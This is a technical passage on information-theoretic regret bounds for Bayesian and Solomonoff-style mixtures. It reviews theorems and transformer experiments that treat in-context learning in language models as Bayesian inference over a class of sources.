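A bound can permit bad predictions that the predictor does not make. For example, two deterministic sources could each have a shortest program of roughly 10,000 bits. The first prints 640 randomly chosen tokens and then repeats a single word forever, while the second prints that word 640 times and then the random tokens. On a prompt of 640 tokens, both have the same bound of roughly 10,000 bits.

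The bound is nearly exact for the source that starts with random tokens, as it is for most strings without a pattern. When the source starts with the repeated word, the universal mixture predicts almost as well as it would if the word repeated forever. If a program that prints the word forever is 50 bits long, the regret over the prompt is at most 50 bits.

K(μ) counts every bit needed to describe the source, including bits that affect only what comes after the prompt. Here the repeated word is a simpler substitute for μ, but finding such a substitute generally requires knowing a good deal about μ.

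### When one position has a bound

Some classes rule out a large regret late in the sequence. When tokens are independent given the source, the next-token regret averaged over the prior equals the uncertainty about the token given the earlier tokens, minus the uncertainty that remains when the source is known. The second term is the same at every position, and the first cannot grow as more tokens become available. The averaged regret therefore never increases with position, which explains the B/n bound in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*.

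For a particular source, the regret can rise from one token to the next even when the tokens are independent. An equal mixture of three coins with biases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 shows this when the fair coin is the true one. The mixture's first forecast is one half, so the first flip has no regret. After either outcome, the mixture gives a repeat a probability of 0.62, and the second flip has a regret of 0.043 bits. Averaged over the three coins, the regret falls from 0.185 bits on the first flip to 0.143 bits on the second.

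A forecaster can get a guarantee for every source by changing the predictor slightly. Before token 100, the forecaster computes the mixture's forecast from no earlier tokens, from the last token only, from the last two, and so on up to all 99, then averages these 100 forecasts. With independent tokens, the forecast from the last t tokens has the same expected regret as the mixture has at position t + 1. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the regret of the averaged forecast is at most the average of the 100 regrets. Its expected regret on token 100 is therefore at most B/100 for every source in the class, or 0.2 bits for a million sources.

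The method also works for stationary Markov chains, whose statistics are the same everywhere in the sequence, if each forecast uses at least the most recent token. More generally, *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) shows that the smallest worst-case regret on the next token equals the largest mutual information, over all priors on the source, between the source and that token given the earlier tokens.

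In a *hidden Markov model*, the tokens depend on an unseen state that follows a Markov chain. Even a forecaster who knows the source then benefits from a longer past, so a forecast from only the last few tokens loses something extra. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) proves a lower bound for such models. For k hidden states, the worst-case regret on the next token is at least a constant fraction of

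(the best worst-case total for k − 1 hidden states − a correction)/n.

The correction consists of log(nk) and the prediction error from learning the token probabilities for a single state from one token. When the total is much larger than the correction, no predictor can improve on the total divided by n by more than a constant factor, apart from the difference of one state.

For independent tokens, Hutter also states a bound for each particular source under the ordinary mixture. The expected Hellinger distance at position n is at most a constant times ln (1/w)/n, or K(θ) ln 2/n when the weights are universal and θ is the source's parameter. He gives neither the constant nor a proof. The sum of these bounds over the first n positions grows like ln n, so they are weaker than the bound on the total. They are also loose at large n, since the regret falls exponentially in a finite class and has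 the explicit rate d/(2n) in a smooth family.

### Errors that arrive late

Without independence or stationarity, the regret can all occur late in the sequence. If two equally weighted deterministic sources first differ at token 1,000, the average regret over the first 1,000 tokens is 0.001 bits per token, but the mixture incurs the full bit at token 1,000.

With a larger class of sources, a larger error can occur later in the prompt. Suppose a million equally weighted sources each print zeros up to some position and ones from then on, and each switches at a different position. If the true source switches at position 1,000, the mixture gives the first 999 zeros almost full probability, with a combined loss of 0.0014 bits. More than 999,000 candidates then remain, and only one of them predicts a one next. The loss on that single token is therefore 19.9 bits, nearly the whole bound. The earlier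 tokens could not have reduced it, because all the remaining candidates had predicted them identically.

The universal class contains all such sources, which is why it permits only weak bounds at a fixed position. After n ones in a row, M gives a zero a probability of about

2^(−K(n)),

where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. A program that prints n ones and then a zero needs to specify little more than n, so M cannot give the zero much less than this. For most n, the probability is at most about 1/n, which resembles Laplace's rule.

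The probability is much higher when n has a short description. Hutter calls such positions "magic instance numbers" and uses 2²⁰ as an example. Writing out a typical number of that size takes at least 20 bits, whereas "2 to the power 20" takes about 8.5 bits by his formula for K, ignoring constants. M therefore assigns a change after 2²⁰ ones a probability over a thousand times higher than a change after a typical number of ones of similar size. Hutter does not find this absurd, and mentions the software problems that people anticipated for 1 January 2000. The probabilities of a wrong symbol along the all-ones sequence still have a finite sum, so large spikes must be rare. If the forecaster does not know where the sequence began, averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the spikes.

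For other sequences, Hutter's upper bound on the probability of a wrong symbol at position n is, up to a constant factor,

2^(2Km − K(n)),

where Km is the length of the shortest program whose output starts with the sequence so far. If Km is 100 bits, the bound is above 1, and so uninformative, until K(n) exceeds 200 bits. By Hutter's formula for K, that requires a sequence of at least about 2¹⁸⁵ symbols.

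### Conditioning on the prompt

All these limits on position n are averages over the prompts that μ might have produced. Someone who already has a prompt x can ask about the future after this particular one. The mixture's forecasts after x are those of a new mixture over the same class, whose prior weights are the posterior weights given x. Dominance applies to the new mixture without any change, so

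future regret after x ≤ log (1/w(μ | x)).

Chernov and colleagues note this bound for any countable class. It covers the sum over all future tokens and so also the next one.

With the coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, the flips 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 give the 0.8 coin a posterior weight of 64/65. If it is the true coin, the expected regret over all later flips is at most 0.022 bits. If the first two flips are zeros instead, its posterior weight is 1/17 and the bound is 4.09 bits. This exceeds the 1-bit bound for the entire sequence because the mixture predicted those two unlikely zeros 3.09 bits better than the true coin did. A bound on the expected total allows such prompts as long as they are rare.

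The forecaster can compute the posterior weight of every source in a small class but does not know which source is true. A posterior weight of 0.98 for one source is a good reason to trust the next forecast only if the prior was reasonable and the class contains the true source or one close to it.

The bound is also too high when the posterior is split among many sources with the same future. Suppose a source flips a fair coin 1,000 times and then prints a fixed random string of 1,000 bits, and suppose the flips happen to match that string. The source's program is about 1,000 bits long and gives the flips the same probability as an ordinary fair coin, so its posterior weight in the universal mixture M is still only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But a short program that flips a coin 1,000 times and then repeats the results has the same future after these flips, and M gives it a much larger weight. The future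 regret is therefore small, although the posterior bound for the original source is about 1,000 bits.

### How much of the source is in the prompt

Chernov and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how hard it is to describe the source to someone who has the prompt. K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can read x as an additional input. For every computable source μ, every prompt x and every continuation y, they prove that

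log₂ [μ(y | x) / M(y | x)] ≤ K(μ | x) + K(length of x) + a constant.

The right side does not depend on y, so it bounds the future regret in bits however long the continuation is. In the example with the repeated flips, K(μ | x) is a small constant because the prompt already contains the string.

The proof builds a new source inside M's class. For the first l tokens, this source behaves like M. It then reads those l tokens, runs every possible program on them, and predicts the rest with a mixture of the resulting sources, in which a program that is one bit longer has half the weight. A description of the new source needs only the number l, so M gives it a weight of about 2^(−K(l)). Within it, μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ | x)). Applying dominance twice gives

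M(xy) ≥ 2^(−K(l)) · 2^(−K(μ | x)) · M(x) · μ(y | x), up to a constant factor,

and dividing by M(x) gives the theorem.

A sequence that repeats one image illustrates the improvement. Each token is an entire picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 256³ possible colours per pixel. A random picture therefore has a complexity of 3 · 2²¹, or about 6.3 million bits, and this is also the original bound on the total. After the first picture, a very short program can compute the source by copying that picture. K(μ | x) and K(1) are then both constants, so the bound on all future regret is also a constant.

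M still incurs about 6.3 million bits of log loss on the first picture, since nothing could have predicted it. But a wrong guess counts as only one error, however low the probability M gave the correct answer. For losses with an upper limit, Chernov and colleagues can therefore replace the original bound with at most 2 units for each of the first l positions and use the conditional bound afterwards. The total number of errors on the repeated picture is then a constant instead of millions.

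The same reasoning applies to a prompt that contains a program for the digits of π followed by those digits. If the program takes up the first 1,000 bits, the future regret is at most K(1,000) plus a constant, and K(1,000) is at most about 17 bits by Hutter's formula. Without conditioning, the bound for the whole sequence would be about 1,000 bits if the program is incompressible.

Chernov and colleagues prove that the length term is necessary. Let the source print l zeros and then ones forever, and let the prompt x be the l zeros. The position of the switch is given by the length of the prompt, so K(μ | x) is a constant. But the prompt contains no evidence that the switch comes at this position rather than another. M therefore gives the switch a probability of about 2^(−K(l)) and has a regret of about K(l) bits on the next token.

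M can have a large regret after an unusual prompt, even with the simplest source. If a fair coin lands on zero 1,000 times in a row, M assigns a probability near 1 to another zero, and its regret on the next flip is roughly K(1,000)/2 bits. This regret has no upper limit as the run gets longer. A fair coin produces 1,000 zeros in a row with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so prompts like this add almost nothing to the expected total.

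To get a bound that stays small for ordinary prompts, Chernov and colleagues replace the length of the prompt with its *randomness deficiency*,

log₂ [M(x) / μ(x)].

This number measures how much better M predicted the prompt than the true source did. It exceeds d bits with probability at most 2^(−d), so it is rarely large. The new bound also needs a stricter conditional complexity, in which a program that finds μ from a prompt must find the same μ from every longer prompt that begins with it. This prevents the program from using the prompt's length as a hint.

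For a source that repeats a block of n zeros followed by a 1, the older bound on the error after the first block is about K(n), and the new bound is about K(K(n)). If n is a million, Hutter's formula gives at most about 29 bits for the older bound and 9 for the new one, before the constants. The improvement depends on the prompt including the 1 at the end of the block, because a prompt of only zeros does not show where the block ends.

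## Theorems on in-context learning and the class each one assumes

A language model with frozen weights can often translate a new word after seeing a few examples of words with their translations. We can apply the bounds to this ability only if we know which class of sources the model averages over, and we can't determine that class from the training text. Theorems on in-context learning therefore assume a class, and most then use dominance in their proofs. They differ most in how they treat a prompt that joins separate examples, because such a prompt rarely looks like a document from the training text.

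### The cost of joining examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over hidden sources. In the paper's model, every training document has a hidden *concept*, such as "short biography", drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the tokens. A language model that fits such text exactly is a Bayesian mixture over concepts.

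A prompt made of examples does not come from any of these sources. A biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while a prompt about nationalities goes from "German" to a delimiter, such as a line break, and then to the next person's name. If the right concept gives each delimiter a probability of 1/1,000, the bound for a source outside the class grows by about 10 bits per example, or 200 bits after 20 examples.

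Most of that loss is harmless because it falls on the delimiters, not the answers. It does harm if a wrong concept predicts the delimiters better than the right one does. Suppose each example supplies 6 bits of evidence against a rival concept that starts with a million times the prior weight of the right one. The table shows the base-2 logarithm of the odds for the right concept.

| Delimiter's probability under the rival | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 20 |
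|---|---|---|---|
| the same as under the right concept | 10.1 | 40.1 | 100.1 |
| 10 times higher | −6.5 | 6.8 | 33.6 |
| 100 times higher | −23.2 | −26.4 | −32.8 |

In the last row, every further example makes the prediction worse.

Xie and colleagues exclude this case with a *distinguishability condition*. For every rival concept, the relative entropy summed over the tokens of one example must exceed the sum of two error terms, one for crossing a delimiter and one for starting a new example. The second term is log (1/c), where c is a lower limit on the probability that the right concept gives to each hidden state at the start of a document. These probabilities add to 1, so c is at most one over the number of states. With 100 hidden states, each example must therefore supply more than 6.6 bits of evidence against every rival, even if the delimiter term is zero.

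Under this condition, the mixture's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity, regardless of the prior weights. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it guarantees nothing for any finite number of examples.

If the concepts vary continuously, some are always too close to the right one to satisfy the condition, but their forecasts are also close to its forecasts. For smooth families, Xie and colleagues bound the excess error rate, again with infinitely many examples, by g⁻¹(C/(k − 1)), where k is the length of each example, C is proportional to the error terms, and g is a fixed function. Since g(δ) is about δ²/2 for small δ, the bound falls only as 1/√k when the examples are long, which is slower than the rate of roughly 1/k that they describe. For example, when C/(k − 1) drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound drops from 0.44 to 0.14.

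### How many examples are enough

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replaced the infinite limit with a finite number of examples. Their concepts can be any distributions that satisfy three conditions. Every concept has a prior weight of at least c₃, so there are at most 1/c₃ of them. Every concept gives every token a probability above c₂. The text before a line break is nearly independent of the text after it, where c₁ measures the degree of independence and equals 1 when it is exact.

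Let T be the length of an example in tokens, D the smallest relative entropy per example between the right concept and a rival, and δ the permitted chance of failure. The proof requires the larger of these two numbers of examples:

16 T² ln² (1/c₂) ln (1/δ) / D²

2 [T ln (1/c₂) + ln (1/c₃) + a smaller term] / [D − 8 ln (1/(c₁c₂))]

The smaller term depends on c₁ and on the best answer's margin over the others. The prior weight appears only inside a logarithm, as it does in the bound on total regret.

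Suppose the examples have 20 tokens, the token floor is 1/100,000, D is 100 nats, and the rarest concept has a prior weight of one in a million. With exact independence and 95% confidence, the first expression gives 254 examples. The second gives about 62, and the prior weight accounts for 3.5 of those. The proof handles one rival at a time, and a simple union bound over all the rivals raises the first number to about 1,400.

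These figures are far above the handful of examples usually put in a prompt, and no choice of tasks makes them that small. One token can supply at most ln (1/c₂) nats of evidence, so D is at most T ln (1/c₂), and the first expression is never below 16 ln (1/δ), or 48 examples at 95% confidence. Because of the term for the joins, 8 ln (1/(c₁c₂)), the theorem also does not cover examples of eight tokens or fewer, such as a word and its translation. The proof treats every join as if the least probable token had occurred there, and the term for real joins may be much smaller. The theorem's main contribution is therefore the logarithmic dependence on the prior weight.

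The guarantee holds even if the labels in the prompt are replaced with random ones, because the inputs can still identify the concept. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it. The guarantee does not cover tasks outside the class. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, a small transformer trained on five concepts failed on prompts from new concepts.

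### Regret on the answers alone

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, return to log loss and count only the answers. For a perfectly trained model, they bound the average regret per answer over t examples, compared with the best concept in hindsight, by

log (number of concepts) / t,

when all concepts have equal weight. When the true concept is also the best in hindsight, the bound is log (1/w)/t for any prior. There is no joining cost, because the prompt follows the same model as the training sequences. The result is dominance divided by t, so it does not limit the regret on the last answer separately.

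The proof works for every sequence if the questions reveal nothing about the concept. If they do reveal something, a misleading question can shift the posterior towards a wrong concept before the answer arrives. The bound still holds in expectation, because the expected regret on the questions cannot be negative.

Zhang and colleagues also treat an imperfectly trained model. The expected regret per answer is then at most a constant times

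log (1/w)/t + κ · b · Δ.

Δ bounds the average distance between the trained model's forecasts and the mixture's, and b is another constant. κ bounds the ratio of any prompt's probability in use to its probability in training. If a prompt comes from a concept with weight w and makes that concept almost certain, κ must be about 1/w. A weight of one in a million therefore adds 20 bits to the first term's numerator but can multiply the training error by a million. Each join that appears in every prompt but has probability 1/1,000 in training text multiplies κ by another 1,000. More examples do not reduce the second term.

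The formula for Δ gives no useful number for a realistic network. It measures distance by total variation, which never exceeds 1. For 12 layers of width 768, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a trillion training tokens, one term of the formula exceeds 15,000, not counting its unspecified constant. Wies and colleagues avoid this calculation by assuming that the model's forecasts are accurate after every possible prefix, including those that never occur in training, but a low average training loss does not ensure this.

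### Learning which tasks exist and recognising one

A model learns much of what it needs for a prompt before it sees the prompt. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, separate the two stages. All documents share some unknown structure ψ, such as the grammar of the language and the range of tasks. Each document also has its own unknown source θ. For M documents of T tokens, the average log loss of the exact Bayesian predictor is the sum of three terms:

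- the loss that remains even when θ is known,
- the information that all the documents together contain about ψ, divided by MT,
- the information that one document contains about its own θ once ψ is known, divided by T.

This is an equality, and it holds even when tokens are dependent, no matter how long a document's early tokens influence later ones. The last two terms are regret averaged over the prior, so they can be small even when the regret on a rare task is large.

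The theorem treats a prompt as one more document. Given ψ, the documents are independent draws from the same distribution, so a new one is expected to add no more information about ψ than the earlier ones did on average. The prompt's total regret is therefore at most the information about ψ per training document plus the information about the prompt's own θ. Suppose ψ takes 10 billion bits to describe, there are a billion documents, and each follows one of a million sources. Then ψ contributes at most 10 bits and θ at most 19.9, so the regret averages at most about 1.5 bits per token over a 20-token prompt and 0.03 over a 1,000-token prompt.

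Jeon and colleagues apply the result to documents generated by a mixture of N transformers. After enough training documents, the remaining regret is at most log(N) divided by the prompt length, because all that is left to learn from the prompt is which transformer generated it. They use this bound to explain learning from short prompts, which they say Xie and colleagues' theorem does not explain.

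The explicit bound becomes small only after a very large number of documents. For example, suppose the vocabulary size, embedding dimension and attention dimension are all 1,000, the context and documents are 1,000 tokens long, and there are ten layers. Suppose also that the parameter controlling how many of the N transformers are in use is 1,000. After a billion documents, the bound on the extra loss from having to learn the transformers is 137 nats per token, while a forecaster who gives every token equal probability has a total loss of only 6.9 nats per token. The bound falls below 0.01 nats per token after about 30 trillion documents. The actual extra loss may be much lower, but the theorem does not establish that.

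### A grammar instead of a list of tasks

A fixed list of concepts cannot explain how a model handles a task that combines familiar operations in a new way. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, use an open-ended class instead. Their documents come from a probabilistic grammar whose rules can pass variables along and repeat an operation on different objects. A document's structure is a tree of rules, and its description length is the number of nodes. The idealised predictor averages over all documents the grammar can generate and over the places in them where the prompt could begin.

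Consider a function that maps inputs to answers, such as countries to their capitals, and a tree of D nodes that expresses it. Hahn and Goyal's first theorem states that over prompts with 1, 2, …, n different inputs, the expected number of wrong answers is of order

Rₙ + D.

Rₙ is the *iteration complexity*, the extra description length needed to repeat an operation n times instead of performing it once.

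The proof first builds a tree that generates the entire prompt. At most three extra nodes turn the function into an input–answer pair with a separator, Rₙ more repeat the pair, and c₀ more place the repetition inside a document. If the rarest rule in the grammar has probability 2^(−ρ), each node reduces the tree's probability by a factor of at most 2^ρ. This gives a lower bound on the predictor's probability for the prompt. The probability of choosing these particular inputs cancels, because the comparison source also picks them at random. Dominance then bounds the log loss on the answers, and each wrong answer costs at least 1 bit. With the constants written out, the number of errors is at most

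ρ (Rₙ + D + 3 + c₀) + log₂ (1/c₁) + log₂ (average document length + 2),

where c₁ is the chance that the document actually uses the repetition.

Hahn and Goyal acknowledge that the bound can be vacuous for short prompts. Suppose D = 2, Rₙ = 1, c₀ = 2, c₁ = 1, the rarest rule has probability 1/1,000 and documents average 500 tokens. The bound is then 89 errors, which is vacuous for a prompt with 20 examples. Much of the bound's size comes from treating every node as if it used the rarest rule. If the eight rules in the tree each have probability ¼, the tree takes 16 bits to encode and the bound falls to 25 errors.

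The argument has the same form as the K(μ) bound for Solomonoff's mixture, with weights that fall exponentially in description length, but it uses a different description language. On a universal machine, a program that matches 195 countries with a given list of capitals needs over 1,000 bits just to record the pairing. In Hahn and Goyal's illustration, the grammar already contains the pairing, and the function has a description length of 2. The training corpus thus supplies much of what a universal machine would have to read from the program, but the guarantee covers only tasks that the grammar can express.

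The grammar must also be able to express repetition. An ordinary context-free grammar has no general way to apply one operation to a list of different objects, and its iteration complexity is infinite for n above 1. With a loop rule, the whole prompt is a single repeated structure, so the joins no longer add bits separately for each example. If the probability of n repetitions falls as n^(−q), the loop adds about (q − 1) log₂ n bits. For q = 3, that is 6.6 bits for 10 examples and 13.3 for 100.

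Hahn and Goyal sketch why this growth can be unavoidable. They add a rule that generates correct pairs and then ends with a random answer. After n correct pairs, the predictor must assign a probability of about 1/n to a wrong answer, so its log loss grows as log n. Solomonoff's mixture has a similar problem when the symbol changes after n identical ones. Hahn and Goyal's example does not show that the number of errors grows, since the correct answer can remain the most probable throughout.

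A second theorem covers *chain-of-thought* prompts, which include an intermediate step. When a task applies one function after another, the predictor must identify the whole composition to answer directly. If the examples show the intermediate result, the errors in each step have a bound that depends only on that step's own function, averaged over possible choices of the other function. The errors may still add up if the two steps fail on different inputs. Giving the intermediate result after the answer does not help, because the predictor must still answer the composed task first.

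### Claims that language models approximate M

If a trained language model approximated Solomonoff's mixture M closely enough, its total regret would be at most about K(μ) for every computable source μ, even if the source didn't come from a particular list of tasks or grammar. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim that training approximates M and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff's forecasts. They turn a trained model into a set of programs, each containing a compressed version of the text and a random seed for generating a continuation. Summing the programs' weights gives a computable prior, M̄.

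They prove that M̄(x) ≤ M(x), since M̄ adds up only some of the programs that M includes. A regret bound needs an inequality in the other direction: to inherit M's guarantee, M̄ would have to be at least a fixed fraction of M. Multiplied by a suitable constant, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip also satisfies the proved inequality, even though it learns nothing from a prompt.

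The second theorem compares next-token forecasts for long contexts. Wan and Mei calculate that M̄'s forecast is about t²/(4(t + 1)²) times the language model's, where t is the context length. The factor is the same for every token, so it disappears when the forecasts are rescaled to sum to 1. The calculation relates the language model to M̄, a prior built from that model. The remaining step, from M̄ to M, is an assumption. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) report in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a later version of Wan and Mei's work states this assumption explicitly.

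The construction also treats the trained weights as part of the universal machine, so they add nothing to program length, even though a billion 16-bit weights contain up to 16 billion bits. On a machine without the weights, M's regret is at most the language model's regret plus the length of a program for the model, but this inequality does not bound the model's regret in terms of M's.

Wan and Mei use the K(μ) bound for M to explain why examples in a prompt help, but they do not derive a bound for the language model at any finite prompt length. No fixed computable model can have M's guarantee for all computable sources and all lengths, because every computable predictor has infinite total loss on some computable sequence. A theorem could cover a smaller class of sources, but it would have to specify the class and show that training gives those sources enough weight.

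Zenil and colleagues argue that minimising next-token loss fits whatever distribution the data come from, and does not by itself produce a mixture weighted by program length. This leaves open what happens when the data do come from such a mixture. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes related training data, in which a small recurrent program, drawn afresh from a known prior, generates each sequence. The model can therefore predict well only by inferring the program from the tokens so far. The class is much broader than a short list of concepts but much narrower than all programs. A perfectly trained model would satisfy the regret bounds of the mixture over this class, but these would not guarantee good predictions on ordinary text unless some programs in the class predict that text well.

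Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of existing language models on sequences of digits from a fixed class of programs. A mixture that gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule a weight of 0.1 can never have a log loss more than 3.32 bits above that rule's. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits above it, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. These gaps rule out a weight of 0.1, but not every universal mixture. If the rule needs a 25-bit program on some machine, M's loss can be up to 25 bits above the rule's under the dominance bound. A gap that keeps growing with sequence length is stronger evidence against a universal mixture, because any fixed positive weight puts a limit on the gap. Over 256 symbols, the gaps for the three models closest to the 3.32-bit limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as they would if the rule had a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192, while the gaps for others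 kept growing.

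## What trained transformers pay, measured in bits

In an experiment on in-context learning, we can choose the class of sources that a theorem would have to assume. If a known family and prior generate all the training data, we can compute the exact mixture that minimises the training loss and compare a trained network with it, token by token. Feder and Urbanke did this for six kinds of source. They drew new source parameters for every training sequence, so memorising earlier sources could not help a network predict the next one. The network could learn only the family and the prior, which all the sequences shared. The exact mixture has both built in, but not the parameters of the test sequence.

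When test sources are drawn from the training prior, a network's regret is, on average, this mixture's regret plus the network's extra loss compared with the mixture.

### Coins and other visible structure

For the coins, Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer transformer on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on uniformly random biases. Each had about 117,000 parameters and was trained on 1.28 million sequences. On test coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's (standard error 0.015). The exact mixtures for the same two priors differed by 2.290 bits. On sequences drawn from the prior it was trained on, neither transformer had a total loss measurably different from the exact mixture's. For the two-bias coins, the difference was 0.0017 bits (standard error 0.0013).

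The gap between the transformer and the mixture was larger on richer sources. In one family of 64-token sources, each token stands for a pair of values from two Markov chains, and the assignment of pairs to tokens is the same in every sequence. Over 1,024 predictions on these sources, a two-layer transformer's total loss was 7.2 bits higher than the mixture's. The difference was 31.7 bits in another family, where each token has its own independent table of next-token probabilities.

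### A hidden encoding

The gap was largest when each sequence had its own encoding, or assignment of pairs to tokens. This 16-token experiment has 259,459,200 distinct encodings, so the exact mixture loses at most log₂(259,459,200) ≈ 27.95 bits from not knowing the encoding. Feder and Urbanke measured this loss at 27.50 bits over 1,024 predictions. The 0.45-bit difference is the average uncertainty about the encoding left after the last prediction.

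By then the encoding hardly matters for the next token. The mixture's next-token regret is 0.0378 bits, compared with 0.0373 when the encoding is given. Almost all of this regret comes from estimating the transition probabilities. The two Markov chains have 58 free probabilities between them, and the parametric estimate d/(2n) gives 0.041 bits.

The transformers' total loss was higher than the mixture's by these amounts:

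| Layers | Training sequences | Run 1 (bits) | Run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 108.4 | 105.4 |
| 2 | 25.6 million | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 6.4 million | 94.1 | 56.0 |
| 4 | 25.6 million | 88.8 | 37.2 |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 9.6 | 8.5 |

For the two-layer models, imperfect imitation of the mixture adds about four times as much loss as not knowing which of 259 million encodings is in use. The choice of random seed can also matter more than not knowing the encoding. For example, two four-layer models with the same settings and 25.6 million training sequences differ by 52 bits in extra loss. Only the eight-layer models, with about 26 million parameters, have an extra loss well below 27.5 bits.

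The two-layer models probably made little use of the hidden pairs. After 1,024 tokens, those with the shorter training had next-token regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, higher than the 0.124 bits of a mixture that ignores the pairs. That mixture learns a separate set of next-token probabilities for each of the 16 tokens, so it has 240 free probabilities instead of 58.

Training the two-layer model on four times as many sequences reduced its gap at the last token only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits in one run. Doubling the eight-layer model's data cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Feder and Urbanke expect the gap to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the training data if the architecture can represent the mixture, and to stop shrinking if it cannot.

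They suggest that the extra layers are needed to count which tokens follow which, compare the counts, and infer the pairs, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not examine the networks' internal computations. The eight-layer gap is largest at intermediate lengths, about 0.02 bits after 256 tokens, when several encodings still have substantial posterior weight.

### Outside the training family

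A transformer trained on one family may keep that family's assumptions when they no longer hold. In Feder and Urbanke's relabelling test on the 64-token sources, the mixture's regret approaches 2.237 bits per token for the more predictable group. After 1,024 tokens, the mixture's regret was still slightly higher, at 2.299 bits, and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. At this rate, every 50 further tokens add more regret than the two-layer models' total extra loss on hidden encodings. Imitating the mixture more closely does not help. Two four-layer models did so and still had regrets of 2.300 and 2.305 bits.

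Predictors adapt slowly when the source changes midway. Feder and Urbanke replaced both Markov chains after 256 tokens without telling the predictors. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's regret was 0.416 bits and the mixture's was 0.417, more than six times as high as without the change. Both predictors still gave weight to evidence from the old chains.

Within the training family, the same transfer of assumptions is useful. In one family, a single unknown table of token frequencies influences what follows every token. When a token appears for the first time, the mixture can therefore use what followed other tokens, and after 64 tokens this lowers its loss by 0.799 bits compared with a uniform forecast. An eight-layer transformer lowered its loss by 0.793 bits. In a control family where other tokens carry no such information, a transformer lowered its loss by less than 0.0005 bits, as expected.

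A trained transformer may not match the mixture on unfamiliar sequences. The transformer trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 was also tested on a coin that switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. After 228 flips, its next-token regret was 0.174 bits lower than the mixture's. Training penalizes a network very little for deviating from the mixture on sequences that neither coin is likely to produce, and in this test the deviation happened to reduce regret.

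### From a list of tasks to a continuous family

Feder and Urbanke drew new parameters for every sequence, but a real training set contains a limited number of tasks. A network could average over only those tasks or over a wider family from which they might have come. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which average a transformer learns in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a linear function of eight variables with random coefficients. The prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples, and the network predicted each output.

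With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the error of a mixture over the list on those tasks but did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards *ridge regression*, which is the best predictor when the coefficients have a normal prior. Training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the mixture over the list below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it.

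Behaving like ridge regression improves predictions on new tasks but worsens them on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues used squared error, but the trade-off can also be calculated in bits. For 2¹⁵ equally weighted tasks, the mixture over those tasks has a total regret of at most 15 bits. The mixture with a normal prior has an average regret of about 22 bits over 16 examples. Behaving like ridge regression therefore adds at least 7 bits per prompt to the regret on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the mixture over the training tasks, but it is still close to a Bayesian mixture over a different class.

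The threshold depends on the model and its training as well as on the tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that more layers or wider embeddings raise it, while stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowers it. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied a kind of task diversity other than the number of tasks and found a similar transition. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a transition known from simple, evenly spread tasks persists when the training tasks have more structure, and its location does not depend on the test tasks.

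*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the threshold as a tradeoff between fit and simplicity. The list of tasks fits the training data better but is more complex. As training continues, the advantage in fit grows until it outweighs the complexity penalty. With many tasks, the penalty is so large that this takes far longer than a typical training run.

### When the list takes over

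*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the amount of data at which the change happens in a model simple enough to solve. There are D topics, each a probability distribution over K words, and each training document consists of T words drawn independently from one topic. The D topics form a finite class, so the mixture over them has a total regret of at most ln D nats on a document. For a new topic, the best predictor is Laplace's rule for K words, whose next-token regret is about (K − 1)/(2t) nats after t words.

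The formula of half a logarithm per parameter now applies to the training corpus. The topics have D(K − 1) free probabilities, so N documents contain about

(D(K − 1)/2) ln N nats

of information about them. One more document adds D(K − 1)/(2N) nats. Dividing by T gives the extra loss per word of an ideal learner that must estimate the topics from the corpus:

D(K − 1)/(2NT) nats.

This becomes small only when the corpus has many more words than there are free probabilities in the topics.

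Laplace's rule is easier to learn because it doesn't depend on the number of topics. Cagnetta and Christensen treat it as one of a family of linear maps with K² parameters, so estimating it adds about K²/(2NT) nats per word to the prediction error. It becomes worth learning once this added error is below its average advantage over a uniform forecast. For 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, that requires at least about 10 documents, while the list of topics becomes learnable at around 128. With 8,192 topics, the threshold for the list rises to 2,048 documents and the threshold for Laplace's rule stays the same.

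One-layer transformers followed both scales. With many topics, their loss first fell on both training topics and new ones. As the corpus grew, they learned the training topics and got worse on new ones. With only 32 topics and a vocabulary of 64 words, a transformer's loss on new topics was higher than if it had given every word the same probability. The guarantee for the finite class does not cover documents on new topics.

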